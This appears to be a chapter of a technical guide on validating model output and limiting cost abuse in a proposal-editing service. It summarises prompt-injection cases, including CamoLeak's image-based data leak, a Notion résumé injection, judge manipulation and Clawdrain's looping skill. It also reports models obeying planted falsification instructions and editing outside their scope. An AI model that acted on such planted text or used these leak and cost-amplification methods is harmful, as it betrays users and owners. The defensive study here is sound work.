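The two-step proposal editor limits what a hostile comment can do, but its second model can still return a bad budget section. Output validation is the last chance to stop that section before it is saved or shown. Validation matters even more in a service that sends free-form feedback straight to a model.

The service should first run exact checks that need little computation, and use a second model or a person's time only on revisions that pass them.

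| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | Cut-off replies, stray commentary, a whole proposal in place of one section | False statements in the right format | A good edit that is unusually short |
| Comparison with the previous draft | Changes outside the edit scope | Bad changes inside it | A necessary correction in another section |
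| Removal of active content | Scripts, forms and macros | Misleading plain text | A code sample in a software proposal |
| Control of links and images | Addresses that carry private data out | Data sent through an address the service trusts | A new link to the firm's own portfolio |
| Search for secrets | Known confidential values, text shaped like a key | Encoded or paraphrased secrets | A correct new account number |
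| Second model as judge | Changes in meaning | Small changes inside a broad rewrite, text that manipulates the judge | An honest paraphrase |
| Human approval | Errors the reviewer knows enough to spot | Errors in a long list that nobody reads closely | Every legitimate price change |

### Format and length

In the two-step editor, the code expects a reply with one field containing the text of one section. It can reject a reply that is empty, has an extra field or stops mid-sentence. It can also check that a shortened section is shorter, for example by accepting only text with 40% to 95% of the old word count.

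Length limits easily reject good work. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) had a model reword 80 passages and told it to stay within 15% of the original length. The typical rewrite was almost exactly as long as the original, but 16 fell outside the range. A service that enforced this limit would have rejected a fifth of the rewrites and paid for another model call each time it retried.

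A correctly formatted reply can still be false. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn documents such as safety data sheets, supplier quotes and shipping manifests into structured compliance records. They planted hostile instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions at the end of the prompt, where a service might well put feedback, succeeded 73.2% of the time, and those in the document 57.0%.

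The overall rate is a poor guide to current products, because three of the five models were small open ones and GPT-4o is outdated. The differences between kinds of attack are more useful. Instructions to falsify information worked best, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. They succeeded every time against GPT-4o and 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet. The other kinds of attack succeeded against Sonnet in at most 5% of attempts. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it looks like normal use, where honest users often tell the model that a fact is wrong and needs changing.

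Attacks that changed the structure of the record succeeded 61% to 71% of the time, even though the schema (the formal description of the permitted fields) prohibited extra fields. The models received the schema as text, so they could ignore it. Ordinary code that checked each reply against the schema would have rejected any record with an extra field.

The same code would have accepted a false price. In one test, a planted instruction told the model to change a quoted total of $11,040 to one cent. Claude Sonnet ignored and reported the instruction, but a schema that only requires an amount of money accepts either figure. To tell which is right, the service needs the price from a source the attacker can't write to.

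### Comparing the revision with the previous draft

For example, a user's account can edit only section 2, the budget, of a five-section proposal. The user asks for a shorter budget, and the service sends the whole proposal to the model. The model returns a shorter section 2 but also raises the deposit in section 4.

| Section | Stored text | Text in the revision | May this account change it? | Result |
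|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Budget | The design work will take 12 days at a rate of $600 a day, which comes to $7,200. | Design: 12 days at $600, total $7,200. | Yes | Passes |
| 4. Payment terms | A deposit of $3,000 is due on signing. | A deposit of $8,000 is due on signing. | No | Fails |

The code catches this in four steps:

1. It loads the exact version that the model received and splits it into sections, using markers that the service controls. Headings are unreliable boundaries, because the model can rewrite them.
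2. It splits the revision in the same way and rejects it if a section is missing, repeated or new.
3. It removes harmless differences, such as line endings, from both versions.
4. It compares every section that this account may not change.

Let $E$ be the set of sections the account may edit, $d_i$ the stored text of section $i$, $r_i$ the revised text, and $N$ the function that removes harmless differences. The revision passes only if

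$$N(r_i) = N(d_i) \quad \text{for every } i \notin E$$

$E$ contains only section 2, so the new deposit in section 4 fails the test. The code needs no rule about deposits, and the wording of the feedback can't change the result because $E$ comes from the service's own record of permissions. The service can refuse the whole revision or save only section 2. If it saves section 2, it should still log the attempted change to section 4, which may be the only sign of an attack.

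If the revision had given the cost of the design work as $9,200, it would have passed, because Section 2 is in $E$ and the code never compares it. The service could catch this error by rejecting any shortened section that contains a new figure. But that rule would also reject a revision that correctly added two costs together, and it would pass one that swapped two existing figures. It is safer to keep prices in the database and have the service insert them after the model has finished.

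Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three AI products on 170 tasks in office files and found errors both inside and outside the edit scope. OpenAI's Codex made the requested change in all 50 of the easiest tasks, but in eight spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible. Comparing only cell contents would miss that change, so the code also has to compare the file's structure. Another product, WorkBuddy, changed a payment deadline as requested but dropped the requirement for a compliant invoice. A scope check would pass that revision because the lost requirement was in the passage WorkBuddy had to edit.

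Code is good at finding damage when someone has specified exactly what the edit must preserve. *DocOps* (2026) tested such checks on 180 cases of deliberately damaged documents or missing files, and the checks caught 174. Some of the checks covered content outside the edit scope.

The main drawback of a strict scope check is that an honest edit in one section can require a change in another. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a research paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, which makes the phrase "medium-scale" wrong too. Kruthof found claims that depended on a number in this way in 37.2% of 199 recent papers. In the proposal, a new budget total would make the summary out of date, and a strict scope check would block a revision that corrected both. The service can instead save section 2 and send the summary change to the owner as a suggestion. Letting the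 model edit everything would not guarantee consistency, since the best of five editing systems missed about 30% of the less obvious changes that Kruthof's edits required.

Honest users need to know why the service refused a revision, but detailed rejection messages can help an attacker. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time when the reviewer gave only a verdict and 20.8% when it also gave a location and an explanation.

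### Scripts, links and images

Active content is anything that can act when someone opens a page or file, such as a script, form or document macro. The safest filter keeps only the formatting that a proposal needs, such as headings, lists and tables, and removes everything else. As with hidden text, a filter that removed only known dangers would miss new ones. If a software firm's proposal includes a code sample, the service can display it as plain text.

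An image can leak data without any script, because when the browser requests the image, it sends any private text in the image's address to whoever runs the server.

CamoLeak, a 2025 attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, used images to leak secret text despite two protections. Omer Mayraz found the flaw in June 2025 and explains it in Legit Security's *CamoLeak*. GitHub allowed browsers to load images only from its own domains. Images from elsewhere had to go through Camo, a GitHub proxy that fetches an image only if its address has GitHub's signature. The assistant couldn't sign a new address containing the stolen text. But Mayraz had obtained a signed address for each character in advance, and hidden instructions made the assistant display the images in an order that spelled out the text. Camo fetched the images because GitHub had signed every address, and the order of the requests revealed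 the text.

In a demonstration, the attack leaked the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project. GitHub fixed the problem by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, and reported the fix on 14 August 2025. In SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub describes the fix more narrowly, as disallowing the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information.

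Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* records that GitHub dealt with an earlier image leak in 2024 by blocking images from untrusted domains. This did not stop the later CamoLeak attack, because a trusted domain fetched images from the attacker's server. The proposal editor can avoid this by displaying only images the owner has uploaded. It can show any new link as plain text, with its full address, until the owner approves it. This delays some legitimate links, but proposals rarely need many new ones.

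These checks have to run before a preview as well as a save. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a résumé with hidden instructions that made Notion's assistant add an image to a hiring tracker. The image's address contained the text of the tracker, including candidates' salary expectations. Notion asked the user to approve the change, but by then it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so refusing made no difference. Notion released a fix on the night of 7 January 2026, the day PromptArmor published its findings.

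Emails and notifications need the same filter. Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user viewed them.

### Searching for secrets

Access keys and payment card numbers have recognisable formats, so code can search for them. The service may also store values that a user must not see, such as the owner's lowest price, and can search for exact matches. Proposals often contain bank details, so a search by format should flag only values that were not in the previous draft.

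This kind of search misses text that has been encoded, as in Guan's attack on GitHub's agent, or paraphrased. For example, a sentence saying that the firm "could come down by about a seventh" reveals a 15% discount without containing the number.

A model can also reveal what it removed by mentioning the removal. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, had six models draft messages, reports and code, then told them to leave out an item the user had requested. About half of the final texts mentioned the removal, and a reader given only the final text could recover the item in about 13% of cases. The reader recovered 18.7% of withdrawn personal details but none of the withdrawn passwords and keys, so a search for text that looks like a password would have missed these leaks.

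Most announcements of the removal came before or after the requested document, so a strict format check that keeps only the document removes them. In ordinary conversations, 56.9% of full replies mentioned the removal, but only 4.6% did so inside the document. Deleting the sentence that mentioned the removal reduced the number of recovered items from 303 in 1,239 texts to 24.

The search has to cover every field a user can see, including warnings. In one test by Watson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet flagged a confidential reference number that didn't belong in a supplier's document, but repeated the number in its warning.

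### A second model as judge

Exact checks can't detect whether a shortened paragraph still contains the same promise. A second model can compare the old and new passages and may detect that a limit on expenses has been dropped or that "may" has become "will".

Kaliutau tested four models as judges by making one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". The judges first saw each change in an otherwise unchanged passage, then in a broader rewrite that kept the altered sentence word for word. In a third test, they saw the same rewrite with a short checklist that covered such things as certainty, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved, out of its valid replies.

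| Judge | Change alone | Change inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The middle column is closest to a refinement loop, where a harmful change is usually part of a general rewrite. In one case, DeepSeek detected that "often" had become "always", but classed the change as minor and approved the passage. The checklist helped a great deal for very little money, but its false alarms are harder to judge because Kaliutau didn't test honest full paraphrases. The acceptable version in this test only added a heading, and GLM with the checklist still rejected it in 8 of 77 cases.

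When a document has a clear structure, code can check it more reliably than an LLM. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote programs to compare documents of 52 kinds, and found that GPT 5.4's judgements matched the programs' scores only moderately well. A program that reads recipes will always detect a change from 200 grams of butter to 800. The same method suits price tables.

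A judge also has to read the revision, so instructions in the revised text can manipulate the judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 25.3% to 45.7% for GPT-4 (2023) and Claude-3-Opus (2024). Using several models together helped. Attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three and 26.8% against a committee of five, though a committee of five needs five model calls. Detectors are not a dependable substitute. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes three that missed 40% to 100% of one kind of attack on judges.

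The service can limit this risk by letting the judge reject a revision but never overrule a failed exact check. An attacker who controls the judge can then get a revision approved only if it would have passed without a judge. Isolating the judge from tools and private data limits the harm further.

### Human approval

The owner should approve anything the service is about to send to a client, and any change where a mistake would be serious, such as a change to prices, payment details, deadlines or contract terms. Approval has to come from someone with authority over the text, who may not be the person who sent the feedback. Kaliutau recommends putting the original wording next to the edited sentence when the exact commitment matters. This makes it easy to see the difference between $7,200 and $9,200, and an owner who knows the real price can catch the error that the scope comparison missed.

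If the owner must approve price changes, every legitimate one takes some of their time. If the owner must also approve punctuation changes, they will probably start approving changes without reading them, so routine wording changes should go through without approval.

### Comparing each round with an approved baseline

If each revision is compared only with the draft before it, small changes can add up. A rule that lets a section lose up to a fifth of its words in each round would allow five rounds to cut it to $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of its original length.

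Once an error is saved, the service also protects it from unauthorized changes. If the $8,000 deposit reaches the stored draft, perhaps because of a bug, the service will treat it as correct in the next comparison. It will then reject a revision that restores the $3,000 deposit if the account that started the round may edit only section 2.

The service should therefore keep an approved baseline, the last version that someone with authority over the whole proposal read and accepted. Comparing a revision with the last draft tests whether this round stayed within this user's edit scope, while comparing it with the baseline tests whether an account with the right permissions made every change since the last approval. The baseline comparison catches the $8,000 deposit, because section 4 has changed and the service has no record of an authorized account changing it. The baseline must be updated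 only when a person approves a new version. If it were updated automatically after each round, it would be the same as the last draft.

Drafts can also get worse over many rounds without an attacker. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure pieces of code in C and Java. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to improve each piece over ten rounds with each of four kinds of request. This produced 400 code samples. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original code had no known vulnerabilities, so this increase must be measured from a later round. The average number of vulnerabilities of any severity rose from 2.1 per sample in the first round to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

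Requests to improve security introduced the fewest vulnerabilities but still introduced some. Shukla and colleagues recommend that a person review the code between rounds and that no more than three rounds run in a row without review.

Newer models do much better, though they still damage documents. Laban and colleagues asked 19 models to make reversible edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again, so a perfect model would return the original document. After 20 edits, GPT-4o scored 14.7 out of 100, GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9. Seventeen of the models kept Python code almost intact. This is some reason to think current models would do better than GPT-4o in Shukla's experiment, but preserving code is easier than adding features to it safely.

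Occasional large errors caused about 80% of the damage, so a sudden large difference from the last draft should trigger an alarm. Damage was also greater in longer documents. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 after 20 edits, compared with 59.9 for documents of about 10,000 tokens. Sending the model one section at a time should therefore reduce accidental damage and limit how much of the document an attack can affect.

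Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with limited human checking, and notes that working products can reduce the damage with verification loops. One way to verify a revision is to compare it with the approved version, but after many honest rounds of editing almost every sentence will differ. The comparison is more useful if it focuses on figures, names, dates and conditions, which should rarely change when someone only asks for better wording.

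## What repeated refinement costs and how attackers raise the bill

The provider charges for a revision even if the service's checks reject it. Output validation therefore protects the draft but doesn't limit spending, and an attacker who only wants to run up the bill can send feedback that passes every check. The bill depends mainly on how many rounds the service runs, how much text it sends in each, and how many model calls it makes per round.

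### The cost of N rounds

Let $S$ be the number of tokens in the system instructions, $D$ the number in the draft and $F$ the number in each piece of feedback, and assume that all three stay the same size. If the service sends only the latest draft, the model reads $S+D+F$ tokens in each round. Over $N$ rounds it reads

$$I_{\text{latest}} = N(S+D+F)$$

The loop in *Self-Refine* keeps every earlier draft and comment. In round $k$, the prompt contains $k$ drafts and $k$ comments, so the total is

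$$I_{\text{full}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[S+k(D+F)\bigr] = N(S+D+F) + (D+F)\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

The last term comes from keeping the history. It grows with the square of $N$, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples it. The model writes $ND$ tokens in both designs.

Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the draft 3,000 and each comment 100, and the owner runs 20 rounds. If each prompt includes only the latest draft and comment, the model reads 82,000 tokens in total. If each prompt also includes the full history, the model reads another $3{,}100 \times 190 = 589{,}000$, for a total of 671,000. It writes 60,000 tokens either way.

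Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. At those rates, the 20 rounds cost $0.76 with only the latest draft and $1.94 with the full history. The full history makes the input eight times larger but the bill only two and a half times larger, because each output token costs five times as much as an input token. On the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both totals are four times higher. Any reasoning the model does before it answers would add to the output.

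Old drafts account for nearly all the extra input. A service that kept every comment but only the latest draft would send 101,000 tokens and pay $0.80.

### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, providers give a discount when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, because they can reuse the work they did on that text. The match has to be exact, and Anthropic notes that a change anywhere in the shared beginning means recomputing everything after it.

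A loop that keeps its full history suits this rule well, since each prompt is the previous one with a new draft and comment at the end. On Sonnet 5.5, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10. If the previous prompt is still in the cache at every round, the service stores 63,000 tokens over 20 rounds and reads 608,000 from the cache, so the input costs $0.22 instead of $1.34.

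Caching saves little in a loop that sends only the latest draft, because the text changes right after the instructions. OpenAI requires at least 1,024 matching tokens on its recent models, so 1,000 tokens of instructions are too short to cache. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* lists a minimum of 512 for Sonnet 5.5 on Amazon's cloud, but caching the instructions would save less than four cents over the 20 rounds at Anthropic's own prices.

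The discount also depends on timing. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes run from the start of a request, so a reply that takes four minutes leaves about one minute for the next round to begin. If an owner spends ten minutes reading each revision, every round misses the cache and the service pays the higher storage price for the whole prompt each time.

The table shows the total cost, including output, at Sonnet 5.5 prices.

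| Design | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest draft only, no caching | $0.76 | $3.82 |
| Full history, no caching | $1.94 | $34.51 |
| Full history, cache found every time | $0.82 | $5.32 |
| Full history, cache expired every time | $2.28 | $42.39 |

An attacker can make the cache expire by waiting six minutes between rounds. A hundred rounds would then take about ten hours and cost eight times as much as the same rounds sent quickly. Anthropic sells a one-hour cache that would prevent this, and OpenAI's cache lasts 30 minutes by default, but an attacker can wait longer than either. Summarising the conversation to shorten the prompt can also reset the cache.

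### How one click becomes twenty calls

The calculations so far assume one model call per round. A service that tries to improve quality automatically may make many more calls each time the owner presses the button.

Suppose one click starts five inner rounds. In each round, the service requests three candidate revisions in parallel, then has a critic choose the best and comment on it. That makes $5 \times (3+1) = 20$ calls. At Sonnet 5.5 prices, a call that writes a candidate costs 3.8 cents if it receives only the latest draft. A critic call that reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and all three candidates, then writes 350 tokens, costs about 2.4 cents. The click therefore costs $0.69, 18 times the price of a single revision, but a limit that counts clicks would count it as one request.

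Retries after failed validation add more calls. If checks reject a fifth of honest revisions, as the length limit would have done in Kaliutau's rewording test, the service averages 1.25 attempts per accepted revision. An attacker can make failures much more common. With three retries allowed per candidate, one click can trigger up to $5 \times (3 \times 4 + 1) = 65$ calls, which would cost $2.41.

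The checks that protect the draft can help the attacker raise the bill. When the subcontractor asks for a new account number on the last page, the scope check rejects every revision that contains it. If the service retries with the same feedback, the model will probably make the same change and fail again. The account number stays correct, but the service pays for all four attempts. The service therefore has little reason to retry after a failed scope check, though retrying after a reply was cut off halfway might well work.

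### Denial of wallet before language models

The term denial of wallet comes from serverless computing, where a developer uploads a small program, called a function, and pays a cloud company for the time it takes to run on each request. On an ordinary server, a flood of requests uses up capacity and the application stops working, which is denial of service. A serverless platform runs more copies of the function to handle the flood, so the application keeps working but the developer's bill rises.

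Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) published the first academic analysis of denial-of-wallet attacks, *Denial of Wallet*. They defined the attack as deliberately and repeatedly making large numbers of function calls until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. Earlier names included "financial exhaustion attack" and "denial of capital", and an OWASP report on serverless security was among the first publications to use the current name. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) connects the attack to an older idea in cloud security, economic denial of sustainability. Its search for peer-reviewed work on the serverless version found 30 sources, excluding duplicates.

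Nobody had publicly recorded such an attack in 2021, so Kelly and colleagues worked out what one might look like. They thought the most effective form would be a "leech", a program that keeps calling a function slowly enough to pass for normal traffic, for months if necessary. They calculated that 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks photographs, would cost the victim about $40,000 in a month. They concluded that a single machine could not severely damage a properly protected service.

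The price of model calls weakens that conclusion. The 1,000 machines would send about 1.44 billion requests in a month, so each request costs roughly three thousandths of a cent. One round of the proposal editor costs 3.8 cents even when it sends only the latest draft, more than a thousand times as much. Without a limit, a single machine sending 2,000 refinement requests an hour would cost the service about $55,000 a month.

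Kelly and colleagues also describe a plausible motive for a competitor, which could use a leech to drain a start-up's money while making its product look popular. The owners might then borrow or hire based on customers who don't exist. A proposal editor with a free trial would be vulnerable to the same deception, because fake accounts and their revisions would both look like growth.

### Four ways to raise the bill

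The simplest way to raise the bill is to send more requests. An account holder on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another round, and someone who opens many free accounts gets a new allowance with each. A collaborator who cannot start a round can still make one expensive by posting many comments. The two-step editor described earlier makes up to two model calls for each comment, so if the subcontractor posts 500 short comments, the owner's next click on "address all comments" could trigger 1,000 calls. Handling comments separately protects well against injection, but it gives the commenter some control over the bill.

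Longer input costs little at first, but the total grows with every round that includes it. If the subcontractor pastes 100,000 tokens into a comment, the model's first reading costs 20 cents. If the comment stays in the history for 20 rounds, the total is $4 without caching, or $0.44 if the text is read from the cache in every later round. The owner may not notice the extra text, particularly in an editor that folds long comments.

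Some models also cost more per token once the prompt passes a certain length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. The higher price applies to the whole request, including any cached part, and the output price also rises fivefold. The prompt in the full-history example passes this threshold in round 32, but an attacker could make it do so much sooner by padding a comment. If the request itself names the model, an attacker could raise the bill even more easily by choosing Fable 5.2, which costs 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5 for a short prompt.

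Longer output raises the cost faster per token. Asking for more detail everywhere is a normal editorial request, but the added length can compound over repeated rounds. If a 3,000-token draft doubles in each of five rounds, it reaches 96,000 tokens, assuming the model can write a reply that long. Writing those five versions costs $1.86, compared with $0.15 for five revisions at the original length. The attacker can then stop, because every later revision of the full draft will cost at least $0.96 in output alone, even for a minor correction.

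Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an earlier attack called Overthink, which plants decoy problems in text the model retrieves. The model spends tokens on the decoys but still gives the correct answer. A client's brief could bring such a decoy into the proposal editor. Zhou and colleagues point out that the maximum reply length caps the cost of an attack on a single reply. A loop removes that cap because the attacker can get a long reply in every round.

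The fourth method is to prevent a loop from finishing. An automatic critic sends the draft back until it meets the stated criteria, so a user can keep the loop running by asking for something impossible, such as a proposal under 200 words that reproduces every clause of a 30-page brief. Text in the draft can have the same effect if it causes the critic to request another revision every time. In either case, the loop runs until something outside the model stops it.

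Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, built tools that work this way. One group of these tools offers an "iterative refinement" process with five stages: analysis, validation, refinement, verification and finalization. Each stage directs the agent to the next, and the last sends it back to the first on the grounds that the work needs several more cycles. Each call looks like reasonable care about quality. Lee and colleagues had to kill some runs that had used up their budgets, and those runs produced no output.

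### Accidents and attacks

A loop can also run out of control without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of AI agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, reports that agents fell into conversations that kept consuming resources. They also readily answered harmless requests for short jobs by starting background processes with no condition for ending. The proposal editor could have the same problem if an honest owner asked it to keep improving the draft until it was perfect.

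For a deliberate case, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, attacked their own accounts on OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can extend with "skills", files of instructions that other people publish. Their malicious skill claimed that a data provider had to verify each request before answering. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The user asks an ordinary question, such as one about the news, and the agent chooses the skill.
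2. The skill tells the agent to submit a complete list of numbers, in order and without abbreviations.
3. A script checks the list. If the list is correct, the script asks for the next stage, which needs the complete list again. If it is wrong, the agent has to repeat the same stage.
4. After the last stage, the script returns the real answer.

The most demanding version, with a list of 2,000 numbers and five stages, raised the cost of a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2 cents to 29 cents, and the user still got the right answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent did not return the expected result. These are upper estimates, because Dong and colleagues used list prices without cache discounts.

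The experiment shows that the attack works against a real agent with real billing, but not how often criminals use it. Stealing access keys is a more familiar way to spend someone else's money on models, but it depends on weak authentication and doesn't need a loop.

An unusually high bill doesn't show whether the user caused it by mistake or on purpose, because contradictory criteria produce the same calls either way. The service can judge intent afterwards from the account's history, but it has to be able to stop the loop first.

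### What retained text cost in tests

In *Persistent Billable State* (September 2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured what happens when an agent keeps hostile text in its prompt. They assumed that the attacker controls what an already approved remote tool returns. For example, a document search might return a plausible but padded page that says more results follow on page two. The agent keeps the page and requests the next one, and whoever runs the agent pays for it to read both.

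If the tool returns about $T$ tokens each time and the first prompt has $P$ tokens, the input over $N$ calls is

$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

The cost of a refinement loop with full history has the same form. Each round of the editor adds a draft and a comment instead of the tool result that the agent adds.

In a small check with GPT-5.5, when the tool added 400 tokens of padding to its first result only, each of the next three model calls was about 400 tokens longer than in a clean session. When it padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed its task in both cases, so the user would have had no reason to complain.

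The main experiment had 243 executions on six model families, and Zhang and colleagues added 13 on other models for the cost analysis. Of these 256 executions, 78 used a model with a listed price (69 attack sessions and nine benign ones). The attack sessions cost $0.82 on average, and 51 of them cost more than $0.10. The most expensive attack session cost $3.404, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive benign one.

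That comparison overstates the effect of the hostile text itself, because the benign sessions had a different task. When Zhang and colleagues held attack and benign sessions to the same four turns in a separate test, the attacks cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much. Most of the extra cost in the main experiment seems to come from keeping the session going. This explains why limits on growth, calls and spending stopped every recurring attack they replayed.

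Subtle attacks sometimes worked better for the same reason. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions with constant padding ended within two turns. An attack that began with small results and enlarged them later made the model process 17 times the input of the first call. Early stopping protects a proposal editor less, because the owner expects to keep revising and a model that stops after two rounds would seem broken.

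The study's largest number, 14,293, is easy to mistake for a cost. It comes from dividing all the input tokens in a session by the input tokens in its first call:

$$\mathrm{CAF} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{p_1}$$

CAF stands for cost amplification factor, and $p_i$ is the number of input tokens in call $i$. The formula leaves out output tokens, prices and cache discounts. Its baseline is the session's own first call rather than a benign session, so the factor rises in any conversation that continues.

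In the honest 20-round example with full history, the CAF is $671{,}000 / 4{,}100$, or about 164, even though there is no attack. Without caching, the session costs only about 51 times as much as its first round, and about two and a half times as much as the same work with only the latest draft. A short first prompt inflates the CAF further. If a session began with a 100-token prompt, a CAF of 14,293 would mean 1.43 million input tokens, which cost $2.86 on Sonnet 5.5. That is a lot for one request, but it is not 14,293 times the normal bill.

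### Comparing the published multipliers

Four recent studies report very different multipliers for attacks of this kind, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | What the multiplier compares | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Results from an approved tool | All input in a session with the input in its first call | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Descriptions and replies of a tool | Output tokens with and without the attack | 658 |
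| Lee and colleagues | 14 extra tools | Total tokens with and without the attack | 142.4 |
| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | Input tokens with and without the attack | 16.4 |

Zhou and colleagues report an increase in cost per query, but they measure cost by the number of output tokens. The 658-fold increase is for Mistral-Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens per query under attack and 87 without it. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 81,830 tokens under attack, but its increase was only 315-fold because it normally wrote 260. A model that usually gives short answers can therefore have a higher multiplier even if the attack adds fewer tokens.

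Lee and colleagues' results have the same problem. In their tests with Qwen-Code, a coding agent, MiniMax-M2 had the highest multiplier, 142.4, and used 6.5 million tokens per problem. GLM-4.6 had a lower multiplier, 101.3, but used 33.8 million tokens because it needed more to begin with. These averages come from only seven programming problems, and the agent could run for up to 1,000 turns.

A larger multiplier can mean a smaller bill. At Sonnet 5.5 prices, the 57,255 output tokens behind the 658-fold increase would cost 57 cents, plus the cost of input tokens. The 33.8 million tokens behind the 101-fold increase would cost at least $68 without caching. Neither team used Sonnet 5.5, so these costs are only illustrative, but they show why a service should look at dollars per request before multipliers.

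The gap between Zhou's result and Dong's is more informative, because both attacks make the agent submit a long list of numbers in stages. Output rose at least 65-fold on every model in Zhou's simulated agents, but it rose between 2-fold and 16-fold in the OpenClaw deployment. The models in OpenClaw could run code, so they wrote scripts to produce the list instead of writing out each number. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in a request, and most of its extra cost came from reprocessing the agent's instructions and history. A normal OpenClaw request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, which also kept the multiplier down.

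Simulations without such tools may therefore exaggerate the effect on a deployed agent. They may still be reasonably accurate for a simple text editor, which cannot write a script to avoid generating a long draft.

A correct final answer is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Under Zhou's attack, Llama-3.3-70B still completed 96.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 98.1% normally. Lee and colleagues found that most models lost little accuracy on science questions, but three models' accuracy fell below 10% on one set of programming tasks. A service that monitors only the quality of its revisions would notice drops that large but miss attacks that leave quality nearly unchanged.

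All four studies tested agents that call tools, so their results apply most directly to editors with an automatic critic or outside tools, where a model decides whether to continue. If a person has to start each round, hostile text by itself can't extend the session, and the attacker has to send more requests or wait for the owner to send them. Retained text adds to the cost of both kinds of editor, because that cost depends only on what the service puts in each prompt.

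## Authentication and ownership checks

Authentication and ownership checks let the service refuse a request before it builds a prompt or pays for a model call. Looking up an account's permissions costs almost nothing, while one round of the proposal editor costs about 3.8 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The checks are also ordinary code, so an attacker can't change their result by injecting instructions. They fail when developers leave one out or put it in the wrong place.

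Two open-source projects show where that happens. Open WebUI is a self-hosted chat platform whose users can share notes, message channels and saved prompts. Chainlit is a toolkit for building chat applications. Both store text that belongs to particular people and pass some of it to a model, though neither is a proposal editor.

Suppose a request to refine draft 123 carries a session cookie, the draft number, the version the user was looking at and the numbers of the comments to address. The service should then do five things in order:

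1. Identify the account from the session, never from the body of the request.
2. Confirm that this account may edit the draft, and not only view it.
3. Check every other identifier in the request.
4. Check again just before saving.
5. Charge the round to the account that made the request.

The table lists flaws from 2026 that correspond to the first four steps. Severity is the score from 0 to 10 under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

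| Step | Flaw | What a caller could do | Affected versions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CVE-2026-45396 | Submit feedback under another user's ID | Open WebUI before 0.9.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | CVE-2026-45349 | Continue another user's conversation | Open WebUI before 0.9.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | CVE-2026-44569 | Change or delete other people's messages | Open WebUI before 0.6.19 | 7.1 |
| 2 | CVE-2026-44564 | Change a shared note with read-only access | Open WebUI before 0.9.0 | 5.4 |
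| 3 | CVE-2026-54015 | Read or delete another user's prompt history | Open WebUI before 0.9.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | CVE-2026-82290 | Change or delete other people's feedback records | Chainlit up to 2.12.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | CVE-2026-59714 | Overwrite messages in other channels | Open WebUI 0.9.5 and 0.9.6 | 7.1 |

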